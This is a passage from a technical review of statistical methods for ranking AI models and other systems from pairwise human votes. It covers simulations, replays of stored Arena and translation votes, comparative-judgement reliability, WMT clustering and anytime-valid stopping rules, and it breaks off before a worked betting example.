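The synthetic data have 8 agents and 50 tasks. The program draws a true order of the agents, then a noisy copy of it for each task. Any two agents adjacent in the true order appear in reverse order on a task 23% of the time at the lower of two noise settings and 37.5% of the time at the higher. The agents' average scores on a task lie between 0 and 100, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 20. Every method runs for 10,000 rounds on the same 100 random seeds.

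At the lower noise setting, the better of two neighbours wins roughly 59% of their comparisons, a gap of about 60 Elo points. For that gap, the theory section's rule for evenly spread votes gives about 530 votes per agent, or 2,100 rounds for eight agents. This agrees well with the experiment, where several methods identified the top three agents in the correct order within 2,000 rounds.

Lanctot and colleagues then repeated the comparison with recorded results of eight agents on 57 Atari games. They drew random scores for each agent using its recorded average and standard deviation. The table shows the average generalised ranking error over 10,000 rounds, and the synthetic data in it use the lower noise setting. For k = 8, this error is the average share of pairs in the wrong order.

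| Method | Synthetic, top 3 | Synthetic, all 8 | Atari, top 3 | Atari, all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging of scores | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| Batch Elo | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

Batch Elo refits all ratings together using every win and loss. Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for scores whose order contradicts as few results as possible, by minimising a smoothed count of the contradictions.

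Simple averaging is among the best methods on the synthetic data and the worst on Atari. The synthetic tasks all use the same scale, and the size of an agent's lead is evidence of its rank. Averaging uses the size of the lead, while the other two methods use only the winner of each comparison.

On Atari, the scores in each game are rescaled so that the weakest agent averages 0 and the strongest 100. If one agent is far ahead in a game, all the others end up close to 0, so a few games with large margins can decide the averages. An error of 0.26 means that about 7 of the 28 pairs were wrong on average over the whole run. That is too large an error over 10,000 rounds to be explained by a slow start, so averaging had most likely settled on a different order that more data would not have corrected.

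The results also depend on how the true order is defined. On Atari, the supposed true order is the one that disagrees least with the 57 games. This favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, which optimises for nearly the same thing. If the true order were instead defined by the highest average rescaled score, simple averaging would be the best method. Rankings differ a good deal between games, and 15 of the 57 put at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents in a different order from the supposed true one.

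Batch Elo does well throughout, though it is never the best method. It ranks third or fourth of ten on the synthetic data, and fifth and third of sixteen on Atari. When Lanctot and colleagues added eight near-copies of existing agents, its error for the top three rose from 0.009 to 0.017, but it remained among the better methods. This is a good argument for the joint refit that Arena and others already use when a leaderboard's operators can't know in advance what their data will look like.

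More elaborate methods did not always do better. Nash averaging treats evaluation as a game between the agents and an opponent who picks the tasks. The opponent favours tasks on which the agents score badly, and the ranking of agents on those tasks can be unusual. On the synthetic data, Nash averaging had an error of 0.124 for the top three, more than ten times that of batch Elo.

The number of tasks can also limit accuracy. Lanctot and colleagues checked 1,000 sets of 50 tasks at the higher noise setting, and in 178 of them some other order agreed with the task rankings better than the true order did. For those sets, even unlimited votes on the same 50 tasks would probably lead to the wrong ranking.

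### How the assumptions decide the answer

The next table shows how much the assumed error rate affects the number of comparisons needed to rank 50 models. It uses K-Sort's assumption that every vote has the same chance of being wrong, whichever models are compared. The first row is the most comparisons merge sort can need, and the others come from Gu and Xu's formula for the best possible sorting with errors.

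| Chance that a vote is wrong | Equivalent gap between the two models | Pairwise votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | about 240 |
| 5% | 511 points | about 470 |
| 24% | 200 points | about 1,700 |
| 36% | 100 points | about 6,100 |
| 48.6% | 10 points | about 590,000 |

The number of votes needed grows more than a thousandfold between the second row and the last. No change of method in any of these simulations has as large an effect. A count such as "716 votes" therefore depends mostly on the assumed error rate and can't be applied to a leaderboard with more closely matched models.

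Ratios between methods carry over somewhat better, but they too depend on the noise. K-Sort's matching rule cut the number of votes to less than a quarter in a test where a single vote could settle a pair. With Bradley–Terry votes, choosing close opponents saved about a third of the votes. Plomecka and colleagues also run their scheduler on a live leaderboard. For two team games, it saved 80% and 76% of the matches in simulation, but 62% and 60% in practice.

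Simulations are more reliable for finding faults in a method. If a rating rule can't recover the true order from many votes that follow its own assumptions, it is unlikely to do better with votes from real people. The experiments above found several problems, including matching that is too narrow, a scheduler that pulls strong models towards the middle, and averages that converge to the wrong order.

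To estimate how many votes a particular leaderboard needs, the simulation should start from that leaderboard's own scores. The estimate will still be somewhat too low, because estimated scores are more spread out than true ones. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points and each model has 200 votes. Chance errors of about 25 points per model widen the spread to about 56 points. Since the number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gaps between scores, a simulation that treats the estimated scores as true will underestimate it by about 20%. Shrinking the scores towards their average before the simulation corrects most of this bias, but it doesn't correct errors in the order of close models. The simulation should therefore be repeated with many sets of plausible scores and the result reported as a range.

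## Replays of recorded votes

A replay uses real votes, so the researcher doesn't have to assume how far apart the models are or how often voters pick the weaker one. The researcher hides the results of a stored set of votes from the matching policy. The policy selects a pair, the program reveals a stored vote for that pair, and the policy uses it to select the next pair. The researcher can run several policies on the same votes and compare their rankings with the ranking from the whole set.

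Replays measure error against the full-data ranking instead of the true one, which makes every policy look better as it uses up the stored votes. If a policy has drawn 5,000 of a model's 10,000 stored votes, the model's score typically differs from its full-data score by 3.5 points and from its true score by 4.9. After all 10,000 votes, the score matches the full-data score exactly but still typically differs from the true score by 3.5 points. If a policy draws only a tenth of the votes, the replay understates the error by about 5%.

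### Arena's adaptive rule

In its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS described a rule that picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the interval on that pair's win rate. For a pair with n votes so far, this is proportional to

σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

where σ measures how variable the pair's results are. If two pairs have equally variable results, the one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as the one with 400.

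For win rates, the adaptive rule needed 4,400 votes to bring the average interval down to a width of 0.2, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed with random pairing. For scores, it needed only 5% fewer votes, 16,400 instead of 17,200, to bring the average interval down to a width of 0.3, or about 52 Elo points.

The two savings differ because the rule is designed to estimate the win matrix, which lists each pair's win rate separately. A vote between A and B adds nothing to the entry for A and C, so moving votes from pairs with narrow intervals to pairs with wide ones improves the estimate. A Bradley–Terry score pools all of a model's votes, whoever the opponent was, so the way those votes are divided matters much less. Leaderboards rank by score, so the 5% saving was the relevant one.

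LMSYS fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 213,576 recorded votes and then drew new votes from the fitted model, so this was not quite a replay. The gaps between the ranked models were realistic, but the votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

### Looking only for the winner

Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, replayed human judgements from 13 datasets of machine-written text, including translations, summaries and paraphrases. They looked only for the top system, defined as the one that wins more than half of its comparisons against each of the others, and every dataset had such a system.

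They tested 13 "dueling bandit" algorithms, which repeatedly choose two options to compare. Each algorithm ran 200 times, and they counted the votes it took to name the right winner in at least 190 runs. The best one, RMED, estimates how likely each system is to be the winner, picks a candidate accordingly, and matches it with the system most likely to beat it. On average it needed 80% fewer votes than uniform pairing, but the saving varied a lot:

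| Dataset | Systems | Stored votes | Votes needed, uniform pairing | Votes needed, RMED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–English translation | 14 | 31,577 | 2,837 | 1,707 |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 11 | 4,809 | 5,893 | 1,162 |
| Text from data (E2E) | 16 | 17,089 | 65,739 | 3,753 |
| Paraphrases (ParaBank) | 28 | 151,148 | 825,211 | 24,132 |

RMED saves more votes when there are more systems. Uniform pairing collects votes on every pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while the votes RMED needed grew only in proportion to the number of systems. Choosing pairs adaptively does not always save votes, though. On the Finnish–English data, three of the seven best algorithms needed more votes than uniform pairing.

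The table shows that uniform pairing needed 825,211 votes on ParaBank, but the dataset has only 151,148, so the program must have drawn the same votes several times. The same happened with seven of the 13 datasets. Drawing 151,148 votes with replacement imitates collecting a dataset of that size again. Since uniform pairing needed over five times as many draws to find the stored winner reliably, a new dataset of the original size could well have a different winner. RMED quickly found the leader in the stored data, but that leader may not be the best paraphraser.

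Many of the stored votes also came from rankings rather than separate judgements. In the translation data, annotators ranked five outputs at a time, and Mohankumar and Khapra split each ranking into ten pairwise results. By Hajek and colleagues' formula, ranking five equally good outputs is worth about 5.4 pairwise votes. If each ranking counts as one vote, that gain is about as large as RMED's, though ranking five outputs takes longer than choosing between two.

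Mohankumar and Khapra used automatic quality metrics to drop weak systems and decide the comparisons where the metric was most certain, which cut the human votes by a further 89%. This requires a good metric, so they left the summary dataset out of this part, as existing metrics agreed with people on it less often than random guessing would.

Concentrating evaluations on the leaders makes the ranking less accurate lower down. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, replayed 290,000 human scores from 37 translation campaigns. Annotators scored each translation on its own instead of comparing two. One policy evaluates each model with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader gets about ten times as many evaluations as the tenth model. Success was measured by a rank correlation that gives most weight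 to the top ranks and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. It averaged 0.951 under this policy and 0.924 under uniform sampling.

They also prove that uniform sampling is best if all ranks matter equally and all models' scores are equally noisy. The proof doesn't account for the gaps between models, so it doesn't rule out saving votes by dropping models whose rank is already clear.

### Sorting with a test for each pair

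Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues try to rank all the models using few votes. Their method sorts the models with quicksort or merge sort. For each pair the sort needs to compare, the program draws votes until a sequential test, which allows a check after every vote, finds enough evidence that one model is better. The sort treats that result as final.

One of the method's two refinements is to choose prompts that are likely to produce a clear winner. An AI model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reads the unused prompts for the pair and ten earlier results, then suggests ten prompts and predicts the result of each. The test adjusts the weight of each vote so that this choice doesn't bias the result.

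The other refinement sets a separate error budget for each pair, because a test that allows more errors needs fewer votes. The program estimates the gap from 20 pilot votes, then allows more errors where a decision would take many votes and a mistake would barely reduce the overall agreement with the votes. Both are true of near-equal models. The allowed chance of error can reach 99%, and the test then stops almost immediately, so the program is practically guessing. The pilot is also too small to identify near-ties reliably, since 20 votes leave the gap uncertain by about ±152 points.

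Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed three datasets. One is the set of 140,000 LMArena votes. Another, PPE, has 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The third is UltraFeedback, for which an AI judge, GPT-4, supplied the ratings. They measured agreement, the share of votes that went to the higher-ranked model, averaged over all pairs:

| | LMArena, 46 models | PPE, 19 models | UltraFeedback, 17 models |
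|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive quicksort, share of votes used | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Adaptive quicksort, agreement | 61.0% | 59.3% | 74.7% |
| Bradley–Terry on all votes, agreement | 62.6% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
| Upper bound on agreement | 63.7% | 60.8% | 75.2% |
| Random order, agreement | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Elimination, share of votes used | 72.9% | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Elimination, agreement | 59.8% | 57.4% | 65.4% |

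The upper bound is calculated from the majority vote on each pair separately, so a single list may not be able to reach it. Merge sort with the same refinements used about as many votes as quicksort and produced slightly lower agreement.

Heckel and colleagues' elimination method used the most votes and had the lowest agreement on every dataset. The high vote use is expected, because elimination can keep close models in the pool for tens of thousands of votes, and these LMArena models have about 4,100 stored votes each. The low agreement is harder to explain, because simply counting wins in 73% of the votes should come close to the full-data order. It may come from the settings or from how the program handled pairs whose votes ran out, so it is weak evidence against elimination in general.

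Most of adaptive quicksort's saving comes from the sorting itself, as tests of the separate parts show:

| Version of quicksort | LMArena, votes used | LMArena, agreement | UltraFeedback, votes used | UltraFeedback, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error for every pair, random prompts | 15.6% | 62.0% | 14.5% | 75.0% |
| 5% error for every pair, chosen prompts | 15.0% | 61.9% | 11.5% | 74.9% |
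| Error budget per pair, random prompts | 13.4% | 61.3% | 11.9% | 74.8% |
| Error budget per pair, chosen prompts | 9.7% | 61.0% | 6.8% | 74.7% |

On LMArena, about three-quarters of the further drop in votes used, from 15.0% to 9.7%, comes from loosening the tests to accept more errors, and the rest from choosing which tests to loosen. When every pair had the same error rate, equal to the average of the separate budgets, quicksort used 11.1% of the votes and also reached 61.0%. Choosing which tests to loosen mattered much more on UltraFeedback, where quicksort still used 11.9% of the votes when every pair had the same looser rate.

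Prompt choice has a modest effect on its own. In tests of single pairs, it needed fewer votes than random prompts in 57.3% of trials on LMArena, 56.8% on PPE and 59.3% on UltraFeedback. With no benefit, the figure would be about 50%. The LMArena result has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. These percentages don't measure how many votes prompt choice saved, but in a synthetic test it used about 27% fewer.

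A different rule, which picks prompts whose winner is hard to predict, did much worse, beating random selection in only 12.2% of LMArena trials. Votes on such prompts are close to coin tosses, so they are weak evidence of which model is better.

### What the agreement score misses

The 46 LMArena models form 1,035 pairs. If two neighbours are 10 points apart, swapping them lowers the agreement for that pair from 51.4% to 48.6%, and the overall average by 0.003 percentage points. Swapping all 46 models in 23 such pairs lowers the average by only about 0.06 percentage points, so a ranking can almost match the full-data agreement even with every model in the wrong place.

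By the same arithmetic, adaptive quicksort's shortfall of 1.6 points is large. If the misordered pairs are 50 points apart on average, the shortfall corresponds to about 116 of them, or 11% of all pairs.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues searched all 3.6 million possible orders of the top ten models in each dataset for the one with the highest agreement, and compared it with the result of adaptive merge sort. On LMArena and UltraFeedback, the two orders had a Kendall correlation of 0.91, meaning 2 of the 45 pairs were in opposite order. On PPE, the correlation was 0.51, with 11 pairs in opposite order, although merge sort's overall agreement was only 1.5 points below that of the full-data fit.

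They attribute the PPE result to limited data, with good reason. Even with all the stored votes, about 78 per pair, a direct test found a significant winner in only 22 of the 45 pairs. Merge sort went against the majority in ten pairs, nine of which were among the 23 undecided ones. But with so many pairs undecided, the stored votes also do not establish the order that the replay treats as correct.

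The comparison with "all votes" makes the saving look larger than it is, since a good agreement score doesn't require all the votes. The fair comparison would be a Bradley–Terry fit to a random sample of the same size, which the paper does not include. The precision rule gives a rough idea of how that would do. The 9.7% amounts to about 9,100 votes, or 396 per model if spread evenly, so the estimated gap between two models has a standard error of about 25 points. Scores that follow a bell curve and produce 62.6% agreement imply a typical gap of about 118 points between two random models. Noise then shrinks the agreement above 50% by a factor equal to the correlation between estimated and true gaps:

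118 / √(118² + 25²) ≈ 0.98

The random sample would therefore reach about 62.3%, more than adaptive quicksort's 61.0%. By the same estimate, a random 2% of the votes would reach about 61.4%. These figures are approximate because real votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the difference is too large to ignore.

Sorting does worse because it keeps only the winner of each test, not how clear the win was. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes the sort collected, as Maystre and Grossglauser propose, would probably recover much of the loss.

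Results from SERPANT, another sequential method, show how little evidence there is for the complete order. SERPANT spreads votes over all undecided pairs and ranks two models only when its test has found a winner. With as many votes as adaptive quicksort used, it decided none of the LMArena pairs, 0.6% of the PPE pairs and 37% of the UltraFeedback pairs. Part of the difference is that quicksort concentrates its votes on fewer pairs, but it also has to return a complete list whether or not the votes support it.

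### Limits of the stored votes

A replay can't measure how many votes it takes to separate close models if the dataset has too few votes to separate them. The LMArena set has only about 91 votes per pair, so a policy that draws more votes for a close pair soon runs out. Zouhar and colleagues note the same limit in their translation data, where the average campaign has 570 items, so no policy can evaluate a leading model more often than that.

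Another problem is that some pairs of models have no recorded votes, and a sort may need to compare any pair. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore kept only a group of models in which every pair had votes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the same dataset, lists 53 models, so they excluded seven. Models with few votes are the most likely to have missing pairs, but a live leaderboard still has to rank them.

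The stored prompts also restrict what a policy can choose. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, prompts in this dataset almost never recur for another pair, so the policy could choose only among the questions visitors had typed for the pair at hand. A shared bank of prompts would offer more choice and might make prompt selection more useful, but a site like Arena cannot use one because visitors write their own questions.

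The votes are also less uniform than assumed in a replay. According to LMArena (2025), they were cast from 17 April to 25 July 2025, and about 30% were follow-ups in a continuing conversation. After each vote, two new models continued the conversation, usually with the previous winner's answer as context. Including these later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. The full-data ranking therefore depends on the mix of first and later votes, and a live policy could produce a different mix.

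The old matching policy affects the reference ranking too. As in Plomecka and colleagues' simulation, the fitted scores can depend on which opponents each model met most often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* points out that two matching policies can lead to different rankings even with unlimited votes from the same people. A new policy's ranking may therefore differ from the full-data ranking without being less accurate. The usual correction weights each vote by one over the probability that the old policy would show that pair. This requires a record of those probabilities, and every pair must have had some chance of appearing.

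Finally, recorded votes can't show how judges would react to a new policy. Zouhar and colleagues warn that annotators who see more and more output from strong models may become stricter during the evaluation. They replayed data from earlier rounds of the WMT translation campaign, which has already used adaptive sampling with live annotators in its 2026 round.

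## Repeated panels of human judges

A replay reuses one set of votes, so it can't show whether other people would produce the same ranking. The direct test is to have a second group judge the same items. Education researchers have done this for years, with essays instead of AI models. In their method, called comparative judgement, teachers pick the better of two pieces of work, and software usually fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices.

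### Reliability and the votes it takes

The usual measure of convergence in this field is scale separation reliability (SSR). It estimates how much of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between the items:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the spread in scores were all chance, SD² and MSE would be about equal and the reliability would be close to 0. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early trial in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios, with about 19 votes per portfolio. The standard deviation of the scores was about 4.5 times their typical error, which gives a reliability of 0.95.

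Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments by San Verhavert and colleagues. An essay needed 10 to 14 votes for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. From their own collection of 101 datasets, Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for at least 0.80, which usually takes about 20 votes per item. (Each vote involves two items, so that means ten times as many votes as items.)

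SSR relies on the standard errors that the software reports, whereas a split-half check measures how closely two groups of judges agree. The researcher divides the judges at random into two groups, fits a separate set of scores to each group's votes, and correlates the two sets. The researcher repeats this for 100 or more random splits and reports the median or mean correlation. This figure underestimates the reliability of the whole panel because each group has only half the votes. A common correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, turns a split-half correlation of ρ into 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

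Across the 101 datasets, the median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half correlation was 0.79. Correcting for the halved votes raises 0.79 to 0.88, so the halving explains most of the difference. The two measures can differ much more in a single study. In one with nine novice judges, the SSR was 0.76 and the split-half correlation was 0.26.

Two halves of one panel are still more alike than two panels recruited separately. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) analysed five assessments that different groups of judges had repeated. They conclude that scale separation reliability (SSR) measures agreement between groups well, but by their own limits it could be anywhere from about 0.15 below the correlation between the groups to 0.3 above it. A reported SSR of 0.80 would be compatible with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.95.

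Reliability also depends on who the judges are. In one of these assessments, two groups of students compared the same 42 CVs, with 15 votes per CV, and reached reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.66. Seven human-resources consultants reached 0.88 with 22 votes per CV. The extra votes alone would have raised the students' figure only to about 0.72, so the consultants probably agreed with each other more than the students did. Where tastes differ, even many votes may not help. Kinnear and colleagues found that three food tastings, of coffee, ice cream and pizza, had reliabilities below 0.80 after more than 100 votes per item.

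### What 0.90 means on a leaderboard

Essays need few votes because they differ so much in quality. Their scores typically have a standard deviation of 260 to 610 Elo points. Models on a leaderboard can be much closer together. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, a reliability of 0.90 requires a squared standard error of one-ninth of 50², or a standard error of 16.7 points. By the ±681/√n rule, that takes about 430 votes per model, and each score still has an interval of about ±33 points. About 30 votes, which are enough for an essay, would give a reliability of only 0.38.

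The table extends this example to other reliabilities. It assumes that scores and errors follow bell curves and a second panel has the same tastes and casts the same number of votes as the first.

| Reliability | Votes per model | 95% interval on a score | Pairs in the wrong order | Pairs ordered differently by the two panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 110 | ±64 points | 18% | 25% |
| 0.80 | about 190 | ±49 | 15% | 20% |
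| 0.90 | about 430 | ±33 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.95 | about 920 | ±22 | 7% | 10% |
| 0.99 | about 4,800 | ±10 | 3% | 5% |

With 50 models, a reliability of 0.90 leaves about 125 of the 1,225 pairs in the wrong order, most of them close pairs. Neighbours in the middle of the list are typically 2.5 points apart, and at that gap the better model is ahead in only 54% of runs. The best two models are on average 20 points apart, and at that gap the better one is ahead in 80% of runs.

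Reliability is therefore a poor guide to the order of neighbouring models, because it compares the errors with the spread of the whole field. Adding five very weak models, 300 points below the average, would raise the reliability from 0.90 to about 0.97 without making any of the other 50 scores more accurate. A high correlation between two leaderboards is a poor guide for the same reason.

### High reliability from random votes

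Some assessments use adaptive pairing, which matches essays with similar current scores. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment tested such figures by simulation in 2015. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, summarise his finding that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 from random data, for which the correct value is 0.

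Suppose 160 essays are equally good and judges choose by tossing a coin. The early adaptive software began with four rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs essays with the same number of wins. After those rounds, about ten essays will have won every comparison and about ten will have lost every one, by chance.

Random pairing would also produce about ten unbeaten essays, but Swiss pairing puts them further above the average. An unbeaten essay's fourth win is over an opponent that had won all three of its earlier comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit raises an essay's score more for beating a strong opponent. Essays with four losses end up further below the average for the same reason.

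The later rounds do little to correct this because they pair essays with similar scores. The model predicts a result close to 50–50 for these pairs, and coin tosses fit that prediction well. Under random pairing, the top essays would regularly be compared with the bottom ones and lose about half the time, which would quickly bring the scores closer together.

Finally, the software calculates standard errors as if the pairings did not depend on earlier results. These errors leave out the chance results that widened the spread of scores, so the SSR formula combines an SD that is too large with an MSE that is too small. A reliability of 0.8 requires an SD only about 2.2 times the typical standard error.

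Hamilton and Tawn (2024) show in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that fitting the same votes would give the same scores whether or not the pairs were chosen adaptively. Adaptive pairing causes the bias by making sets of results that give extreme scores more likely.

### Replies and remedies

Alastair Pollitt, who developed adaptive comparative judgement, replied that Bramley's simulations did not resemble real assessments. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then ran a real assessment of 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at 16. One panel judged adaptively chosen pairs, casting 14.4 votes per essay, and another judged random pairs, casting 13.3.

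The adaptive panel's scores had a standard deviation of about 810 Elo points, against 310 for the random panel and 260 for all the votes together. The adaptive panel's reliability was 0.97, but it fell to 0.84 after Bramley and Vitello corrected for the inflated spread using a subset of 20 essays that judges had compared in nearly every combination. The random panel's reliability was 0.72, so adaptive pairing may still have helped, although the two panels had different judges.

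Repeating a ranking with a second panel has given mixed results. Kimbell cites two studies of mathematics work in which the SSR was around 0.9 and the correlations between panels were 0.86 and 0.87. But when two panels ranked essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school diploma, the SSR was 0.95 and the correlation was 0.64. Under the bell-curve assumption, two panels with a correlation of 0.64 would order about 28% of pairs differently, compared with 10% if the correlation were 0.95.

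Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who developed the adaptive software, proposed matching essays less closely than the original system, which aimed for a gap of about 120 Elo points. They recommended a minimum gap of 260 points with at least 15 rounds of judging, or 430 points with at least 12. Bramley told Kimbell that the first version was sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was then still worth it.

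Adaptive pairing often seems to save few votes if it keeps a wide gap between the paired items. A vote between items 260 points apart carries 60% of the information of a vote between equals, and at 430 points it carries 28%. Bramley considers a standard deviation of 330 points realistic for essays, and in such a field random pairs already average about 50%. Pairing essays 260 points apart therefore gives up most of the possible saving, and pairing them 430 points apart does worse than random pairing. In a field with a standard deviation of 1,150 points, the widest that Rangel-Smith and Lynch considered, random pairs average only 17%, so adaptive pairing saves many more votes.

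Hamilton and Tawn keep the close matching but change the fit. The usual penalty on extreme scores depends on an item's share of wins and is zero when the item wins half its votes. Adaptive pairing brings most items close to half, so the penalty has almost no effect when it is needed. A better penalty adds a fraction of an imaginary win and loss to every pair of items, including pairs from opposite ends of the list. On Bramley and Vitello's adaptive votes, the usual penalty reduced the standard deviation from 800 points to 650, and the better one reduced it to 330 or 250, depending on its strength. The stronger setting came closest to the combined data, but it shrank the scores from random pairs too much.

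They also propose a bootstrap correction, which removed most of the bias in simulations. They could not apply it to the real votes because it requires the exact rule for choosing pairs, which was unavailable.

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, choose some pairs at random and prove that their Bayesian scores then converge despite adaptive pairing. They also replace SSR with a measure based on the Bayesian uncertainty in the scores, which rose with the accuracy of the ranking in their simulations. Like SSR, this measure compares uncertainty with the spread of the whole field, so it has the same weakness when applied to items next to each other in the ranking.

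The inflation is worst when items are close and votes are few, as on a new leaderboard with adaptive matching, and it fades as votes accumulate. Operators can check for it by setting aside a share of votes for random pairs and comparing the spread of scores from those votes with the spread from the rest.

### Clusters in translation campaigns

Machine translation researchers have long ranked systems by human votes. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest and publishes the results. Lopez (2012) writes in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* that a human ranking must be "consistent and repeatable" to be meaningful, and there were doubts about the rankings from 2010 and 2011.

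Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested three ways of ranking systems from human judgements. The first was the official method, which averaged each system's share of wins. The second, by Mark Hopkins and Jonathan May, gave each system an average quality and modelled the noise in individual translations and judgements. The third was a version of TrueSkill without its usual extra weight on recent results. Each method learned from between 400 and 6,400 pairwise judgements, then predicted whether other judgements would be a win, a loss or a tie. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over ten language pairs, when all judgements came from researchers.

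| Judgements used | Share of wins | Hopkins and May | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46.0% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| 1,600 | 48.1% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| 6,400 | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

TrueSkill did better with 400 judgements than the official method with 1,600. By 6,400, the methods were practically equal. No method could have exceeded 52.5% accuracy, the result of always predicting the most common outcome for each pair of systems. TrueSkill chose its own pairs, increasingly between closely matched systems, while the other two methods used random pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the early lead came from the rating rule.

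Like the agreement scores in the replays, this kind of accuracy hardly changes when two close systems swap places. WMT responded by publishing clusters of systems instead of a strict order. In their slides for the 2015 translation task, the organisers called a total ranking "somewhat bogus", because many systems used similar technology and the votes contained cycles. To form the clusters, they ranked the systems on each of 1,000 resamples of the votes, dropped each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks, and grouped systems whose remaining ranges overlapped.

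Grouping systems into clusters takes more votes than ranking them in a list, because any number of votes can produce a list. For the 13 French–English systems of 2013, Sakaguchi and colleagues got the same order from TrueSkill with 1,000 judgements as with 25,000, but only the larger number narrowed the rank ranges enough to form useful clusters. The official evaluation used 80,000 judgements and found eight clusters.

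The matching order at 1,000 judgements is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. With about 150 judgements per system, each score was uncertain by roughly ±55 points, while neighbouring systems were on average only about 19 points apart. The procedure may have helped produce the match, since it combined 100 runs that could each select different judgements from the same stored set.

The clusters were more stable than the order. TrueSkill's list swapped the official second and third systems, and the ninth and tenth, but the official results had put each pair in the same cluster. Neuhof and Benjamini found that resampled rank ranges are too narrow when systems are tied, so the boundaries between clusters can still be wrong in that case.

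## When it is valid to stop collecting votes

The score intervals, rank intervals and clusters described so far have their stated error rates only if the leaderboard's operator fixes the number of votes in advance and computes the results once. Most operators instead watch the ranking as votes come in, stop when it looks settled, and collect more when the leaders look close. Choosing when to stop based on the results raises the error rate well above the stated 5%.

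### Why repeated looks mislead

If two models are equally good and the operator runs an ordinary 5% test after every batch of votes, each new test raises the probability of declaring a false winner at some point. The increase shrinks because successive tests share most of their votes, so their errors overlap. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated the probability of at least one false winner in 1969. It is 14% with five equally spaced tests, 19% with ten, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% if voting and testing continue indefinitely.

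If two models are equally good but the test finds a significant difference after 100 votes, one of them has won at least 60 votes, and the leaderboard shows it leading by 70 points or more. More votes would probably shrink that lead, but stopping there makes the error permanent. Under a rule like Arena's, which waits until a model's rating stabilises, the stopping point also depends on the votes.

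Khosravi and Huo measured the effect on a whole ranking. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 test questions, and recomputed the rank intervals at 200 equally spaced points. The intervals had a nominal error rate of 5%, including a correction for the number of pairs. Over 5,000 runs, intervals based on an exact test were wrong at least once in 30% of runs, and those based on the usual normal approximation in 51%. When the intervals were computed only once, at the end, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%. Khosravi and Huo's own anytime-valid method, checked at the same 200 points, was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

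Of the two high figures, 30% is the better measure of the effect of looking. The looks begin after ten questions, where the normal approximation is poor. If two models differ on five of those ten questions and the same one is right all five times, the difference is already significant under the approximate test, even with the correction. Two equal models that differ on five questions produce this result one time in 16.

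Exact ties are the worst case. The rates fell to 9.7% and 18% when only two pairs among the six models were tied, and to 4.6% and 11.7% when there were no exact ties but some models differed in accuracy by as little as 0.4 percentage points.

### A bet that stays fair

Anytime-valid methods measure the evidence that model A is better than model B by the money an imaginary bettor would have after betting on A. The bettor starts with 1 unit and, before each vote, stakes a fraction λ of their current money on A at even odds. A win for A multiplies the money by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ.

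If the models are equal, these two results are equally likely and their average is 1, so the bettor's expected money after the next vote is what the bettor has now. If A is worse, the expected money falls. The bettor can use all past votes to choose each stake, but no strategy makes the expected money grow unless A is better, so a large fortune is evidence that it is.

Suppose many bettors each start with 1 unit, bet at fair odds on votes between two equally good models, and quit if they reach 20 units. Their average holding can't be expected to exceed 1, so no more than one in 20 can be expected to reach 20. The probability that a bettor ever reaches 20, however long the voting continues, is therefore at most 5%. More generally, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, a result Jean Ville published in 1939 and now known as Ville's inequality. Because this limit covers the whole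 series of votes, the operator can check the total after every vote and stop at any time. Statisticians call the bettor's running total an e-process.

Here are eight votes with a stake of 20% each time:

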